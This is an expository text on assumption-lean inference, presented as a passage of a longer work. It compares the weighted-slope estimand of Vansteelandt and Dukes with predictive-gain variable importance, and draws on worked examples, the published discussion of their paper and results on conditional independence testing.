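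Vansteelandt and Dukes (2022), in *Assumption-lean inference for generalised linear model parameters*, argue that analysts use a model for two purposes and rarely distinguish them. One is to summarise how the outcome changes with A, because few people want to know the exact change for every increase in A. The other is to make up for sparse data, because hardly any two people have the same values of many covariates. Analysts mostly choose their assumptions for convenience, often after trying several models on the same data, and then compute confidence intervals as if they had known the model in advance. Vansteelandt and Dukes, like Hines and colleagues, recommend choosing the estimand first, but they use the model to guide that choice.

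### What least squares estimates

Their first example has 50 people, a covariate L with a standard normal distribution, and an exposure A that is 0 or 1. The probability that A = 1 is p(L) = expit(L - L^2), where expit(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-x)). The outcome has a variance of 1 around the mean

mu(A,L) = A - L + 4.5AL + 0.5L^2 - 2.25AL^2.

Exposed and unexposed people with the same L therefore differ on average by D(L) = 1 + 4.5L - 2.25L^2. This is 1 when L = 0, 3.25 when L = 1 and -5.75 when L = -1.

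Suppose an analyst fits an ordinary linear regression of Y on A and L. Let q(L) be the straight line in L that best fits p(L). As the sample grows, the coefficient of A approaches

E[p(L)(1 - q(L)) D(L)] / E[p(L)(1 - q(L))] + E[(p(L) - q(L)) mu(0,L)] / E[p(L)(1 - q(L))].

The part before the plus sign is a weighted average of the differences D(L), so it describes the association. The part after it involves only the outcomes of unexposed people, so it contains no information about the association. This second part is zero if p(L) is a straight line or if the linear model for the outcome is correct. In this example the first part is about 0.96 and the second is about -0.41, so the coefficient converges to about 0.55.

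The coefficient can also consist entirely of the irrelevant part. Suppose a health programme enrols 20% of young people, 80% of middle-aged people and 20% of old people, and the three groups are the same size. The outcome is 1 for everyone young or old and 0 for everyone middle-aged, whether or not they enrol. In a regression that adjusts for age with a straight line, the programme's coefficient is -0.56. A straight line cannot fit the U-shaped relation between age and outcome, so part of that relation ends up in the programme's coefficient.

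The partially linear model, E(Y|A,L) = theta A + omega(L), avoids this problem because omega can have any shape. A standard method for estimating theta, called the E-estimator, relates the outcome to the part of A that L does not predict. If the fitted version of p(L) is accurate, the estimate approaches

E[p(L)(1 - p(L)) D(L)] / E[p(L)(1 - p(L))],

which is a weighted average of D(L) and nothing else. It is about 0.75 in the example. This holds even though the partially linear model is wrong here, since D(L) varies with L.

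However, the usual standard error of the E-estimator assumes that the model is right. When D(L) varies, errors in the fitted p(L) change the weights, and the usual formula omits the resulting variation in the estimate from sample to sample. In simulations of the 50-person example, the estimates varied 16.7% more than their standard errors implied, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 87.3% of the time. With the method that Vansteelandt and Dukes propose, the discrepancy was 3.0% and coverage was 94.9%. The new estimates were only 2.6% more variable than the old ones, so the improvement came mainly from more accurate standard errors.

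### Building the estimand

To choose an estimand, Vansteelandt and Dukes start by imagining that the analyst already knows mu(A,L) for all values of A and L. The analyst would still need a summary, and they construct one in three steps:

1. Choose a scale by choosing a link function g. The identity link, g(x) = x, compares averages or risks by subtraction. The log link compares them as ratios, and the logit link compares log odds.
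2. At each value of L, fit a straight line by least squares to g(mu(A,L)) as a function of A. The slope is Cov[A, g(mu(A,L)) | L] / Var[A|L].
3. Average the slopes over L, with weights proportional to Var[A|L].

The variance in the weight cancels the variance in the denominator of the slope, which leaves

theta = E(Cov[A, g(E(Y|A,L)) | L]) / E(Var[A|L]).

For example, suppose L is sex, half the population are men, and Y is two-hour glucose. Among men, fasting glucose has a variance of 400 and a slope of 0.5. Among women, it has a variance of 100 and a slope of 0.1. Then theta = (400 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.1)/500 = 0.42. Theta is closer to the slope for men because fasting glucose varies more among them.

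If the partially linear model holds on the chosen scale, so that g(mu(A,L)) = theta A + omega(L), the estimand equals the model's coefficient, theta. At a fixed L, omega(L) is constant, so its covariance with A is zero and the numerator is theta × E(Var[A|L]). An analyst can interpret the result as an ordinary regression coefficient if the model is right and as a weighted average of slopes otherwise.

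The choice of link changes the value of theta and its interpretation. If the risk is 30% with a high marker and 10% with a low marker, theta is 0.20 with the identity link, 1.10 with the log link and 1.35 with the logit link. None of these requires the data to follow a model with that link. Vansteelandt and Dukes suggest choosing a scale on which a constant association is plausible, although they say the identity link may be the easiest to interpret.

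When A is 0 or 1, the weight is p(L)(1 - p(L)). People with a 50% chance of exposure get a weight of 0.25, those with a 10% chance get 0.09, and those with a 1% chance get about 0.01. The estimand therefore mostly describes people who could plausibly have been either exposed or unexposed. Vansteelandt and Dukes compare this to a trial that rarely recruits patients who are almost certain to get the treatment or almost certain not to. They also cite a result by Crump and colleagues that, if the outcome's variance is constant, the effect defined by these weights is the weighted average effect that can be estimated most precisely.

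The weights can change the sign of the average. In the 50-person example, the unweighted average of D(L) is -1.25, while the weighted average is +0.75. Exposed people have much worse outcomes when L is well below zero, but exposure is rare there, so the weighted average gives little weight to people in that range. Stensrud and Sarvet discuss a similar case.

### The criteria behind the choice

Many formulas reduce to theta when the partially linear model is right, so Vansteelandt and Dukes state three criteria for choosing among them:

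- The estimand should equal the familiar coefficient when the model holds.
- It should be defined for both continuous and discrete A, and estimating it should not require the probability density of A given L, which machine learning methods estimate less well than averages.
- It should summarise the association between A and Y at fixed L, for instance as a weighted average of the associations at each L.

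The least-squares coefficient in the 50-person example fails the last criterion. In their reply to the published discussion of the paper, Vansteelandt and Dukes add that the weights should not depend on the outcome. The weights then define the same population for every outcome in a study.

Similar reasoning applies to interactions, meaning how much the association of one exposure with the outcome changes with another exposure. For two exposures with values of 0 or 1, the estimand is a weighted average of the interactions at each L, with the largest weights on people for whom all four combinations of the exposures are reasonably likely.

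### Projecting a whole model or one association

An older approach keeps the conventional regression and reinterprets its coefficients. In *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018), Berk, Buja and colleagues treat the regression as an approximation to the true relation. Its coefficients are those of the best-fitting model of that form, so they exist whether or not the model is true. In *Models as Approximations II* (2016), Buja and colleagues extend the idea from least squares to other kinds of regression. They call such quantities "regression functionals", and statisticians also call them projection parameters.

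This gives every coefficient a definition, but the definition may not be useful. *Models as Approximations II* warns that a functional need not produce meaningful values for every population. The coefficient of -0.56 for the health programme is a valid projection parameter, since it belongs to the best-fitting linear model, but it poorly describes how enrolment relates to the outcome among people of the same age.

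The difference between the two approaches is smaller than it may seem. Buja and colleagues pointed out in the published discussion, as did Hines and Diaz-Ordaz, that the new estimand is also a projection. It is the value of theta that minimises

E[(g(mu(A,L)) - theta A - omega(L))^2]

when omega can be any function. For a given theta, the best omega(L) is the average of g(mu(A,L)) - theta A at that L. Substituting this leaves a simple regression of g(mu(A,L)) on A, after subtracting from each its average given L. The freedom of omega is what prevents a poor description of L from distorting theta. Vansteelandt and Dukes also run a separate analysis for each exposure, so that a poor approximation for one cannot affect the estimate for another.

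Buja and colleagues also suggest checking whether a single slope is adequate by giving more weight to some values of L and recalculating theta. If the slope is the same at every L, no reweighting can change theta. In the glucose example, giving women more weight would move theta from 0.42 towards 0.1, which would show that the slopes differ.

### Estimating it from data

The estimation procedure uses the same kinds of algorithms as the predictive gain:

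1. Use machine learning to estimate E(A|L) and E(Y|A,L). Vansteelandt and Dukes recommend ten folds if the analyst uses cross-fitting.
2. Estimate the average of g(E(Y|A,L)) among people with the same L. If A is 0 or 1, average the two possible predictions using the estimated probability of exposure. Otherwise, fit another algorithm with g(E(Y|A,L)) as its outcome.
3. For each person, start with g of their predicted outcome and subtract the average from step 2. Then add their prediction error, Y minus the prediction, multiplied by the derivative of g at the prediction.
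4. Regress the result on A - E(A|L), without an intercept. The slope is the estimate of theta.
5. Compute a "sandwich" standard error, which most statistical software provides and which does not assume that the regression is correct.

With the identity link, the derivative is 1 and the predictions cancel in step 3, which leaves Y - E(Y|L). The procedure is then to predict Y from L, predict A from L, and regress the errors for Y on the errors for A. Robinson introduced this estimator in 1988 for the partially linear model.

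The logit link needs more care because its derivative at a predicted risk r is 1/(r(1 - r)). If a person with a predicted risk of 20% develops the disease, step 3 adds 5 to their value. If the predicted risk is 1%, it adds 100. A few unexpected cases can therefore strongly influence the result when the outcome is rare.

### Why it needs a bias correction

The simplest estimator would leave out the prediction errors in step 3 and use only the predictions, but it can be biased. Suppose the partially linear model holds with the identity link, and an algorithm estimates everything correctly except that it shrinks the slope of A by 10%. The estimate of theta is then also 10% too low.

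In the same situation, the estimated predictive gain is only 1% too low. The true gain is theta^2 × E(Var[A|L]), and the shrunken slope adds a squared prediction error of 0.01 × theta^2 × E(Var[A|L]). The same error affects an association directly because an association, unlike the best achievable score, is not a maximum.

Adding the prediction errors corrects this. If the fitted slope is too small, Y tends to be above its prediction when A is higher than expected for that person's L, and below it when A is lower. Regressing the prediction errors on A - E(A|L) recovers the missing 10%, so the analyst must estimate E(A|L), which the standard estimator of the predictive gain does not use. The estimand also depends directly on E(A|L), because it is defined by the variation in A at fixed L.

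The correction leaves only squares and products of the errors, so the fits need the same n^(-1/4) rate as for the predictive gain. The E-estimator's bias is also a product, but when the partially linear model is wrong, one factor doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so errors in the fitted E(A|L) affect the estimate directly. That factor is the difference between the fitted outcome among unexposed people and a function that equals it only under the model.

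The interval is also valid when theta is zero. A person's influence on the estimate is then proportional to (A - E(A|L)) × (Y - E(Y|L)), which still varies between people, so the analyst does not have to score two functions on separate halves of the sample.

### Performance in simulations

Vansteelandt and Dukes simulated a binary outcome with ten covariates and a true coefficient of 0.3 on the logit scale. In one setting, the partially linear model was correct and the outcome also depended on the square of a covariate. An ordinary logistic regression that left out the square gave estimates averaging about -0.29, which has the wrong sign. Its intervals covered the true value 26% of the time with 500 people and never with 2,000. The new method, using random forests, was biased by -0.17 with 500 people and by -0.04 with 2,000, and its coverage rose from 89% to 93%. Its estimates were about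 as precise as those from the logistic regression.

In another setting the association varied with a covariate, so the partially linear model was wrong as well. With 2,000 people, coverage was 92% for the new method but 6% for Tchetgen Tchetgen's competing estimator. Coverage was measured against each method's own long-run value, so neither was penalised for having a different target, but the result still depends on the standard errors. Tchetgen Tchetgen replied that the competitor's intervals had been computed as if the partially linear model were true, and that an assumption-lean version is available. The low figure is therefore better evidence against model-based standard errors than against the competing estimand.

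### Birth weight and the First Steps programme

First Steps is a programme for low-income pregnant women and children in Washington State, and one of its aims is to reduce low birth weight. Vansteelandt and Dukes analysed the birth certificates of 2,500 children born in King County in 2001. Without adjustment, participants' babies were on average 66.18 g lighter than non-participants' babies (95% interval for the difference -125.79 to -6.57 g). The other analyses adjust for characteristics such as the mother's race, education, smoking and weight before pregnancy.

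| Quantity | Conventional regression | Assumption-lean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Participation, grams | -13.57 (-76.34 to 49.20) | -5.91 (-85.12 to 73.31) |
| Mother's age, grams per year | 0.037 (-4.40 to 4.47) | -1.39 (-6.32 to 3.54) |
| Interaction of participation and age, grams per year | 2.7 (-6.99 to 12.33) | 6.96 (-6.90 to 20.82) |
| Participation, log odds of low birth weight | -0.038 (-0.55 to 0.45) | 0.01 (-0.43 to 0.44) |
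| Mother's age, log odds of low birth weight per year | 0.037 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.055 (0.03 to 0.08) |

Vansteelandt and Dukes note that an estimate of -5.91 g fits their prior belief that the programme is unlikely to reduce birth weight much. This is weak support for the method, since the two estimates differ by less than 8 g and both intervals are more than 120 g wide. The assumption-lean interval is also about a quarter wider than the conventional one. Adjusting for covariates made a much larger difference than the choice between the two methods. The clearest association is between the mother's age and low birth weight, whose assumption-lean interval lies entirely above zero.

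### When "variable importance" means an adjusted effect

Some statisticians also use "variable importance" for quantities like theta. Van der Laan's *Statistical Inference for Variable Importance* (2006) refers to a variable's "importance/effect". Williamson and colleagues describe this measure as the difference in average outcome between A = a and a reference value A = 0 at the same values of the other covariates, or the average of such differences. Unlike a predictive gain, it can be negative.

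Chambaz, Neuvial and van der Laan (2012), in *Estimation of a non-parametric variable importance measure of a continuous exposure*, extended the idea to exposures with many levels. With a reference value of 0, their measure is the theta that minimises

E[(mu(A,L) - mu(0,L) - theta A)^2],

according to the formula in *Practical targeted learning from large data sets by survey sampling* (2016). It is the slope of the line through the reference point that best describes how the average outcome departs from its reference level. In one application, A is the number of copies of a gene in a cancer cell, Y is how strongly the cell expresses the gene, and L measures chemical changes to the gene's DNA. Chambaz and colleagues use two copies as the reference, since that is the expected number in a normal cell.

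This measure also equals the coefficient in the partially linear model when that model is right. When the model is wrong, the measure can differ from the estimand of Vansteelandt and Dukes. If A is 0 or 1, the measure is the average of D(L) among exposed people. In the 50-person example, this average is about 1.18, while the estimand of Vansteelandt and Dukes is 0.75. The measure requires a reference value of A that some people have at every L. Its influence function divides by the probability of that value, so estimates can be unstable when the value is rare.

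Applied papers use "variable importance" in the same way. *Dimension reduction with gene expression data using targeted variable importance measurement* uses the coefficient in a partially linear model as a measure of a gene's importance. *Using variable importance measures from causal inference to rank risk factors* ranks types of water contact by how much the prevalence of schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, would change if nobody had that contact. Readers who see "variable importance" in a title therefore have to check whether the number measures lost predictive performance or a difference in outcomes.

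### What assumption-lean authors say about prediction

*Variable Importance and Prediction Methods for Longitudinal Problems with Missing Variables* argues that importance measures based on prediction error after perturbing a variable are not statistical or causal parameters, do not describe the process that generated the data, and are hard to translate into the impact of an intervention. The first objection applies to permutation importance for one fitted forest, but not to the predictive gain, which is a population quantity with valid confidence intervals. The other two do apply to the gain, because a doctor cannot learn from it what would happen if a patient's marker changed.

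Hines, who works with Vansteelandt, writes in *Assumption-Lean Inference for Causal and Statistical Questions* (2022) that statistics usually aims to answer scientific questions rather than to predict, and that estimands should express those questions. Hines adds that estimands can also help explain the broad trends in a complicated prediction model.

Although the aims differ, these researchers also value variables by what they predict. In *Variable importance measures for heterogeneous causal effects*, Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt propose a measure of how much a variable helps predict the effect of a treatment, which varies between patients. A variable's importance is the share of that variation that the other variables cannot explain. The formula is the same as for the predictive gain in R-squared, with the treatment effect in place of the outcome. They recommend the measure for choosing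 which variables should define subgroups, among other uses.

### Whether the estimand answers a useful question

The Royal Statistical Society published the paper with 23 comments and a reply, and several commentators doubted that keeping close to a regression coefficient is a good way to choose an estimand. Didelez argues that familiarity does not make a number scientifically relevant. Medical statisticians know hazard ratios well, for example, but their causal interpretation is problematic. If nobody can say what it would mean to set a person's body mass index to 25, giving less weight to awkward cases does not improve the question. Didelez also worries that analysts will lose the warning they get from methods that weight people by the inverse of their probability of exposure, which give extreme weights and wide intervals when exposed and unexposed people are too different to compare.

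Vansteelandt and Dukes agree that an analyst who has a specific causal question should start with it. But many studies explore a relation without any intervention in mind, and making a question precise, as in "what if everyone had the same body mass index?", does not make it realistic. They also say that software often cuts off extreme weights automatically, which hides the warning. Their method aims for a less ambitious estimand from the start, and they recommend reporting the age, sex and other characteristics of the reweighted population so that readers know whom the result describes. If analysts did this, it would largely meet Didelez's concern about the lost warning. The First Steps analysis in the paper does not include a table of these characteristics.

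Shpitser objects that many estimands reduce to the same coefficient but can lead to different conclusions, and that choosing among them remains a "black art". The 50-person example supports this. The average difference is -1.25 unweighted, 1.18 among exposed people and 0.75 with overlap weights, but all three would be equal if the partially linear model held. Vansteelandt and Dukes reply that their criteria and the added requirement on the weights leave few options. This is true if one accepts the criteria, but some of them exist to make estimation easier. An analyst who cares about everyone in the population has a good reason to prefer the unweighted average, even if it is harder to estimate.

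When the association changes sign between groups, no single number describes it well. Vansteelandt and Dukes accept this and suggest also reporting how much the slopes vary across L in the reweighted population. In the glucose example, the weights are 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women, so the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.16 around their average of 0.42.

### One slope for a curved relation

The slopes also don't show whether the relationship between Y and A is curved. Lavine and Hodges use a well-known artificial dataset by Anscombe in which Y rises with A until A is about 11 and then falls. There are no other covariates, so theta is the ordinary least-squares slope, which is 0.5. They consider it a serious mistake to summarise these data with one slope, and blame the rule that the analyst must choose the estimand before seeing the data. They would look at the data first, report a simple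 description that fits, and show how the conclusions change under other assumptions.

Vansteelandt and Dukes sympathise, but they point out that researchers usually want to present one selected model, and that a valid confidence interval must then account for the selection. Their method at least makes it unnecessary to try different models for the other covariates. For the curve itself, they suggest estimating

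E(Var[A|L] g(E(Y|A=a,L))) / E(Var[A|L])

for each value a, which gives the average outcome on the chosen scale as A changes. An analyst can plan this in advance too, so choosing the estimand first does not force anyone to report a single slope. But curves are harder to estimate precisely, and they had not yet developed the method for them.

They also defend the slope because it is often close to an average derivative, which is the average change in the outcome per unit of A if everyone's A rose very slightly. *Optimally weighted average derivative effects* (2023) shows that, with the identity link, theta is always a weighted average of such derivatives. Theta therefore has a clear meaning even when the relation is curved, although positive and negative derivatives can cancel. The same paper notes that the numerator of theta is the "generalised covariance measure", which Shah and Peters use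 to test whether A and Y are independent given L.

### Whether machine learning is accurate enough

Bilodeau argues that the n^(-1/4) requirement rules out many of the algorithms that make the method attractive, including standard neural networks and random forests, and that cross-fitting does not remove the requirement.

Ogburn and colleagues add that cross-validation may not choose good settings for a random forest. They reran the analyses with slightly modified code and found that the estimates were sensitive to those settings. They also computed intervals with HulC, and these were wider. HulC needs the estimator to be about equally likely to be too high or too low, but doesn't need it to be approximately normal.

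Vansteelandt and Dukes reply that other methods based on influence functions need the same rates, and acknowledge that the theory may not describe algorithms as people use them. They advise combining many algorithms, including simple regressions, and using only simple ones in small samples. They also support checking whether bias exceeds the standard error, and using methods that work under weaker conditions. Tchetgen Tchetgen notes that such methods already exist for the identity link.

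One of their own simulations shows the problem. With 250 covariates and 200 observations, the new method had 93% coverage when it used the lasso, which suited the simple relations in the data. When it used the Super Learner, coverage was 13%, and the average error was 0.42 for a true coefficient of 0.2. Coverage with the Super Learner rose to 79% with 400 observations. So combining algorithms does not guarantee valid intervals, even when, as here, the Super Learner combines only the lasso and similar methods.

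Dong, Gao and Linton ask why anyone would need the partially linear model if machine learning can estimate E(Y|A,L) accurately. Vansteelandt and Dukes answer that the model's purpose is to define a summary, which is useful no matter how well we know E(Y|A,L). Such a summary can be estimated fairly precisely without assuming that the model is true, but it leaves out how the association varies, a drawback that Daniel calls "bluntness".

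### Extensions to other outcomes and settings

In 2024, Vansteelandt and Dukes, with Van Lancker and Martinussen, extended the approach to Cox regression, the standard model for the time until an event. The Cox model assumes that the ratio between two people's event rates stays constant over time. When this is false, the usual estimate depends on when participants leave the study, so two studies of the same disease could get different results only because their follow-up differed. Work on continuous exposures, such as *Double Machine Learning of Continuous Treatment Effects with Additive Instrumental Variables* (2026), cites both the extension and the original paper.

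*Assumption-Lean Quantile Regression* (2024) extends the approach from averages to quantiles, such as the median. Zhou and Guo had suggested this in the discussion because outliers can strongly affect an average. A quantile can also be more relevant, for example when doctors are mainly concerned about the lightest babies.

Other papers adapt the estimand to covariates that researchers cannot observe directly. *Substitute adjustment via recovery of latent variables* (2024) reconstructs hidden variables from the data and then estimates theta with the identity link, so its results do not depend on the partially linear model. *Assumption-Lean Post-Integrated Inference with Surrogate Control Outcomes* (2024) also uses estimated hidden variables in place of L, and follows nearly the same steps for other link functions. Both have an additional source of error, because a mistake in reconstructing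 the hidden variables changes which people the analysis treats as alike.

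## When a variable counts on one measure and not on the other

The predictive gain and theta both summarise the function mu(A,L). Under squared error and the identity link, a simple equation connects them and shows how a variable can matter by one measure but not the other.

### An equation that connects the two measures

In their comment on Vansteelandt and Dukes, Hines and Diaz-Ordaz write the best prediction as

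mu(A,L) = theta A + omega(L) + R(A,L),

where R is whatever the first two terms leave out. A conventional analyst assumes that R is zero. The association parameter is instead the theta that makes the average of R^2 as small as possible when omega can be any function.

Substituting the best omega(L), which is m(L) - theta E(A|L), gives

mu(A,L) - m(L) = theta (A - E(A|L)) + R(A,L).

The left side is the change in the best prediction when A becomes available, so the average of its square is Delta. Squaring the right side gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages zero because theta is a least-squares slope, and what remains after a least-squares fit is uncorrelated with the variable in the fit. Therefore

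Delta = theta^2 E[Var(A|L)] + E(R^2).

E(R^2) is also the sum of two parts. Hines and Diaz-Ordaz define lambda(L) as the slope of mu(A,L) on A among people with the same L, and theta is a weighted average of these slopes. The first part, E[(lambda(L) - theta)^2 Var(A|L)], measures how much the slopes differ between people with different L. The second part measures curvature, as the average squared distance between mu(A,L) and the best-fitting straight line in A at each L.

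In the earlier glucose example, theta was 0.42, the slopes for men and women had a standard deviation of 0.16, and the variance of fasting glucose averaged 250 across the two sexes. If the relation is linear within each sex, then Delta = 0.42^2 × 250 + 0.16^2 × 250 = 44.1 + 6.4 = 50.5. The average slope therefore accounts for 87% of the gain, and the difference in slope between the sexes accounts for the rest.

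Theta enters the equation for the gain only as a square, so the gain doesn't show the direction of the association. The gain also doesn't depend on the units of A. Measuring fasting glucose in mmol/L instead of mg/dL makes theta 18 times as large, but it makes the variance of A 18^2 times smaller, so Delta stays the same. Theta doesn't include anything in R, so it can be zero when effects in opposite directions cancel or when a curve has an average slope of zero.

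With other links, the same algebra applies to g(mu(A,L)), so the algebra no longer describes the squared-error gain. Whether theta is zero can also depend on the link. Suppose an exposure raises a risk from 10% to 20% in half the population and lowers it from 60% to 50% in the other half, and everyone has a 50% chance of exposure. Theta is 0 with the identity link but +0.26 with the log link, because doubling a risk is a larger change in ratio than reducing it by a sixth. The examples below use the identity link.

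### Cases where the measures disagree

The table applies the equation to six cases. The last column is theta^2 E[Var(A|L)] as a percentage of Delta.

| Case | Theta | Delta | Share of Delta from theta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A^2 + noise | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Effects of +1 and -1 in two equal groups, half of each exposed | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Effect of +1 in everyone, half exposed | 1 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Effect of +1 in everyone, 1% exposed | 1 | 0.0099 | 100% |
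| Steep ramp near A = 0, then flat | 0.03 | 0.0033 | 2% |
| The 50-person example of Vansteelandt and Dukes | 0.75 | 1.52 | 7% |

In the first case, A and the noise are independent and have standard normal distributions. The covariance between A and A^2 is zero, so theta is zero. The variance of A^2 is 2 and the variance of Y is 3, so knowing A raises R-squared from 0 to 2/3. Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022) use this example in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* to show that a variable can be important for prediction even when its covariance with the outcome is zero.

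Theta is exactly zero only because the distribution of A is centred on the bottom of the curve. If A had a mean of 1 instead, theta would be 2 and Delta would be 6, and the slope would account for 4 of Delta. An exact zero is therefore a coincidence, but theta can be misleadingly small whenever both low and high values of a variable go with a high outcome.

The second case comes from Stensrud and Sarvet's comment on Vansteelandt and Dukes. A treatment raises the outcome by a fixed amount in one group and lowers it by the same amount in another, equally common group. If everyone has a 50% chance of treatment, theta is zero. In their version the outcome has no noise, so R-squared rises from 0.5 without the treatment variable to 1 with it.

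Their own aim was to show that theta can differ from the average treatment effect, which is zero here whatever the treatment probabilities. With effects of +1 and -1, theta is +0.47 if the treatment probability is 0.5 in the group that benefits and 0.1 in the group that is harmed. Swapping the two probabilities changes theta to -0.47 but leaves delta at 0.17. Vansteelandt and Dukes reply that no single number suits such a case, and that the average treatment effect isn't stable either, since its sign depends on which group is more common.

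This reply is fair, but the same objection applies to the predictive gain. The second and third rows of the table have the same Delta, although the exposure lowers the outcome for half the population in the second row and raises it for everyone in the third. Someone deciding whom to expose would need to know which of these is true. Reporting the standard deviation of the slopes next to theta, as Vansteelandt and Dukes suggest, would distinguish the two rows, because it is 1 in the second and 0 in the third.

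The third and fourth rows show how the gain depends on how common an exposure is. Suppose theta is 1, the noise has a variance of 1, and there are no other covariates. With half the population exposed, the gain in R-squared is 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. With 1% exposed, it is 0.0099/1.0099, or about 0.01. In both cases, an exposed person's expected outcome is one standard deviation of the noise higher than an unexposed person's. The second gain is small because A varies so little, as with the coin that rarely came up heads. Overlap with other covariates has a similar effect, because it also reduces Var(A|L).

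Phillips and van der Laan proposed the ramp in another comment, with A uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent of L. As A rises from 0 to a small value e, the average outcome rises steadily by 1, then stays constant. For e = 0.01, theta is 3e - 2e^2, or about 0.03, and Delta is e/3 - e^2/4, or about 0.003. Both measures are close to zero although people with A = 0 have an average outcome 1 unit lower than almost everyone else. Phillips and van der Laan prefer the measure of Chambaz and colleagues, which fits a line through a reference point. With A = 0 as the reference, its value is about 1.5, which they regard as correctly showing a strong effect.

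Vansteelandt and Dukes reply that this result depends on a lucky choice of reference value, and the arithmetic supports them. If the reference is A = 0.5, the measure of Chambaz and colleagues also falls to 0.03. The value of 1.5 also describes the ramp poorly, because the average outcome never changes by more than 1 over the whole range of A. The small predictive gain is easier to justify, since only 1% of people are on the steep part. None of these numbers can replace a plot of the average outcome against A.

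In the last row, theta is a weighted average of the differences D(L) between exposed and unexposed people. The average is 0.75, and the differences have a standard deviation of about 2.7 under the same weights. Theta is still a meaningful average, but because the differences vary so much, it accounts for only about 7% of what the exposure adds to the best prediction.

### What it means for each measure to be zero

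Delta is zero only if mu(A,L) = m(L) except for combinations of A and L that have probability zero, a condition called conditional mean independence. Both terms in the equation must then be zero, so theta is zero too, as long as A varies among people with the same L. Evidence that theta differs from zero is therefore also evidence of a positive gain, but a theta of zero doesn't rule out a large gain, as Y = A^2 + noise shows.

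Even a gain of zero doesn't mean that A and Y are unrelated given L. A marker might leave the average outcome unchanged but make outcomes more variable. It would have no squared-error gain, but it could still improve the width of prediction intervals. Lundborg and colleagues point out that conditional mean independence implies full conditional independence when Y is binary, because the mean of a binary outcome determines its whole distribution. They also note that if A is a binary treatment, L contains all the confounders, and the other standard causal assumptions hold, a violation of conditional mean independence means that the treatment has an average effect in at least some subgroup.

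For a binary outcome, several other performance measures have the same null hypothesis as squared error. Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2013) prove this for measures that include AUC in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*. The best AUC with a new marker equals the best AUC without it only if the marker is unrelated to risk given the other covariates. Accuracy is an exception, as the earlier coin example showed.

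Pepe and colleagues conclude that testing for an improvement in performance is redundant after showing that a marker is a risk factor. They recommend testing the marker in the regression, for which good methods exist, and then estimating the improvement without testing whether it is zero. This advice is sensible if the regression is flexible enough. If a marker raises risk in men and lowers it in women, its coefficient in a model without an interaction can be zero even though the marker improves the best prediction. The test of that coefficient and the test of the gain then have different null hypotheses.

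The advice also avoids a common mistake. Researchers often fit one model with the marker and one without it, then compare their AUCs on the same data with the DeLong test, which assumes that the difference between the AUCs is normally distributed. *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models* (Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino, 2012) shows that this assumption fails if the marker is useless. The two models then rank people almost identically, and the test fails for much the same reason that the ordinary interval for the predictive gain fails at zero.

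In their simulations, the DeLong test was too conservative, so it often missed small and moderate improvements. This helps explain why a marker can have a highly significant coefficient but an apparently insignificant effect on AUC. Pepe and colleagues also found that standard tests that did not account for the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients were extremely conservative. They suggest that AUC is seen as insensitive partly because researchers used invalid tests. The problem Demler and colleagues describe does not arise for markers that predict the outcome, so they too recommend testing the association first and then reporting a confidence interval for the change in AUC.

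### How large an effect each test can detect

Suppose there are 10,000 people, Var(A|L) is 1, and the outcome has normal noise with variance 1. Suppose also that the partially linear model is correct, so Delta equals theta^2, and that all the fitted functions are accurate. The calculations below show how large theta must be for an 80% chance of detecting it.

- **Split-sample test of the gain.** As in the earlier example with 10,000 people, the standard error is sqrt(2/5000 + 2/5000) = 0.028, and a one-sided test at the 5% level needs a gain of about 0.070, which is 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. Theta must therefore be about sqrt(0.070), or 0.27.
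- **Test of theta.** The standard error is 1/sqrt(10,000) = 0.01. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs an effect of 1.96 + 0.842 = 2.80 standard errors, so theta must be about 0.03.

The test of theta can thus detect an effect nearly ten times smaller, even though its two-sided threshold is stricter. An effect of 0.028 produces a gain of 0.0008, and the split-sample test would need about 80 million people to detect that gain with the same power. Quadrupling the sample halves the smallest theta that the test of theta can detect. It also halves the smallest gain that the split-sample test can detect, but that lowers the smallest detectable theta by a factor of only 1.4.

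The difference is just as large for the rare exposure in the table. With 10,000 people, 1% of whom are exposed, the estimate of theta has a standard error of about 0.10, so an effect of 1 is ten standard errors from zero. The gain of 0.0099 is only about a third of its standard error, and the split-sample test would detect it about 10% of the time.

The test of theta does better in these calculations because they assume a constant linear effect. For Y = A^2 + noise, a valid test of theta would reject only 5% of the time however large the sample, while the split-sample test would easily detect the gain. We also can't infer much from these calculations about other tests of the gain. Lundborg and colleagues note that the best possible test in a linear model can detect gains of order 1/n, whereas the split-sample test needs gains of order 1/sqrt(n). Testing whether A improves prediction therefore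 doesn't have to involve this loss of power.

### Why every such test needs assumptions

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that when L is continuous, no test can detect every violation of conditional mean independence and also avoid rejecting too often when there is none. A test that rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which A and Y are independent given L also rejects at most 5% of the time when they are dependent, however strong the dependence and however large the sample.

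When L is continuous, hardly any two people have exactly the same value, so an analyst who sees A and Y rise together can't rule out that both follow some very irregular function of L. Without covariates, the analyst could shuffle A among people and see how often an equally strong relation appears by chance. If L took only a few values, the analyst could shuffle A among people with the same value. With a continuous L, the analyst has to assume that regressions can estimate how A and Y depend on it.

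The result also applies to tests of theta. Theta is zero whenever A and Y are independent given L, so a test that is valid for every distribution with theta = 0 must also be valid for every distribution with that independence. A test of theta can be more powerful than a test of the gain, but neither works without assumptions about the regressions.

### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters propose a test based on two regressions. The analyst predicts A from L and Y from L, multiplies each person's two prediction errors, and divides the average product by its standard error. If A and Y are independent given L, this ratio has a standard normal distribution in large samples. The main requirement is that the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, so a very accurate regression for A can make up for a less accurate one for Y.

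The average product estimates the numerator of theta, so this is essentially a test of theta and has the same power against linear effects. Shah and Peters report that it was competitive with leading conditional independence tests in simulations.

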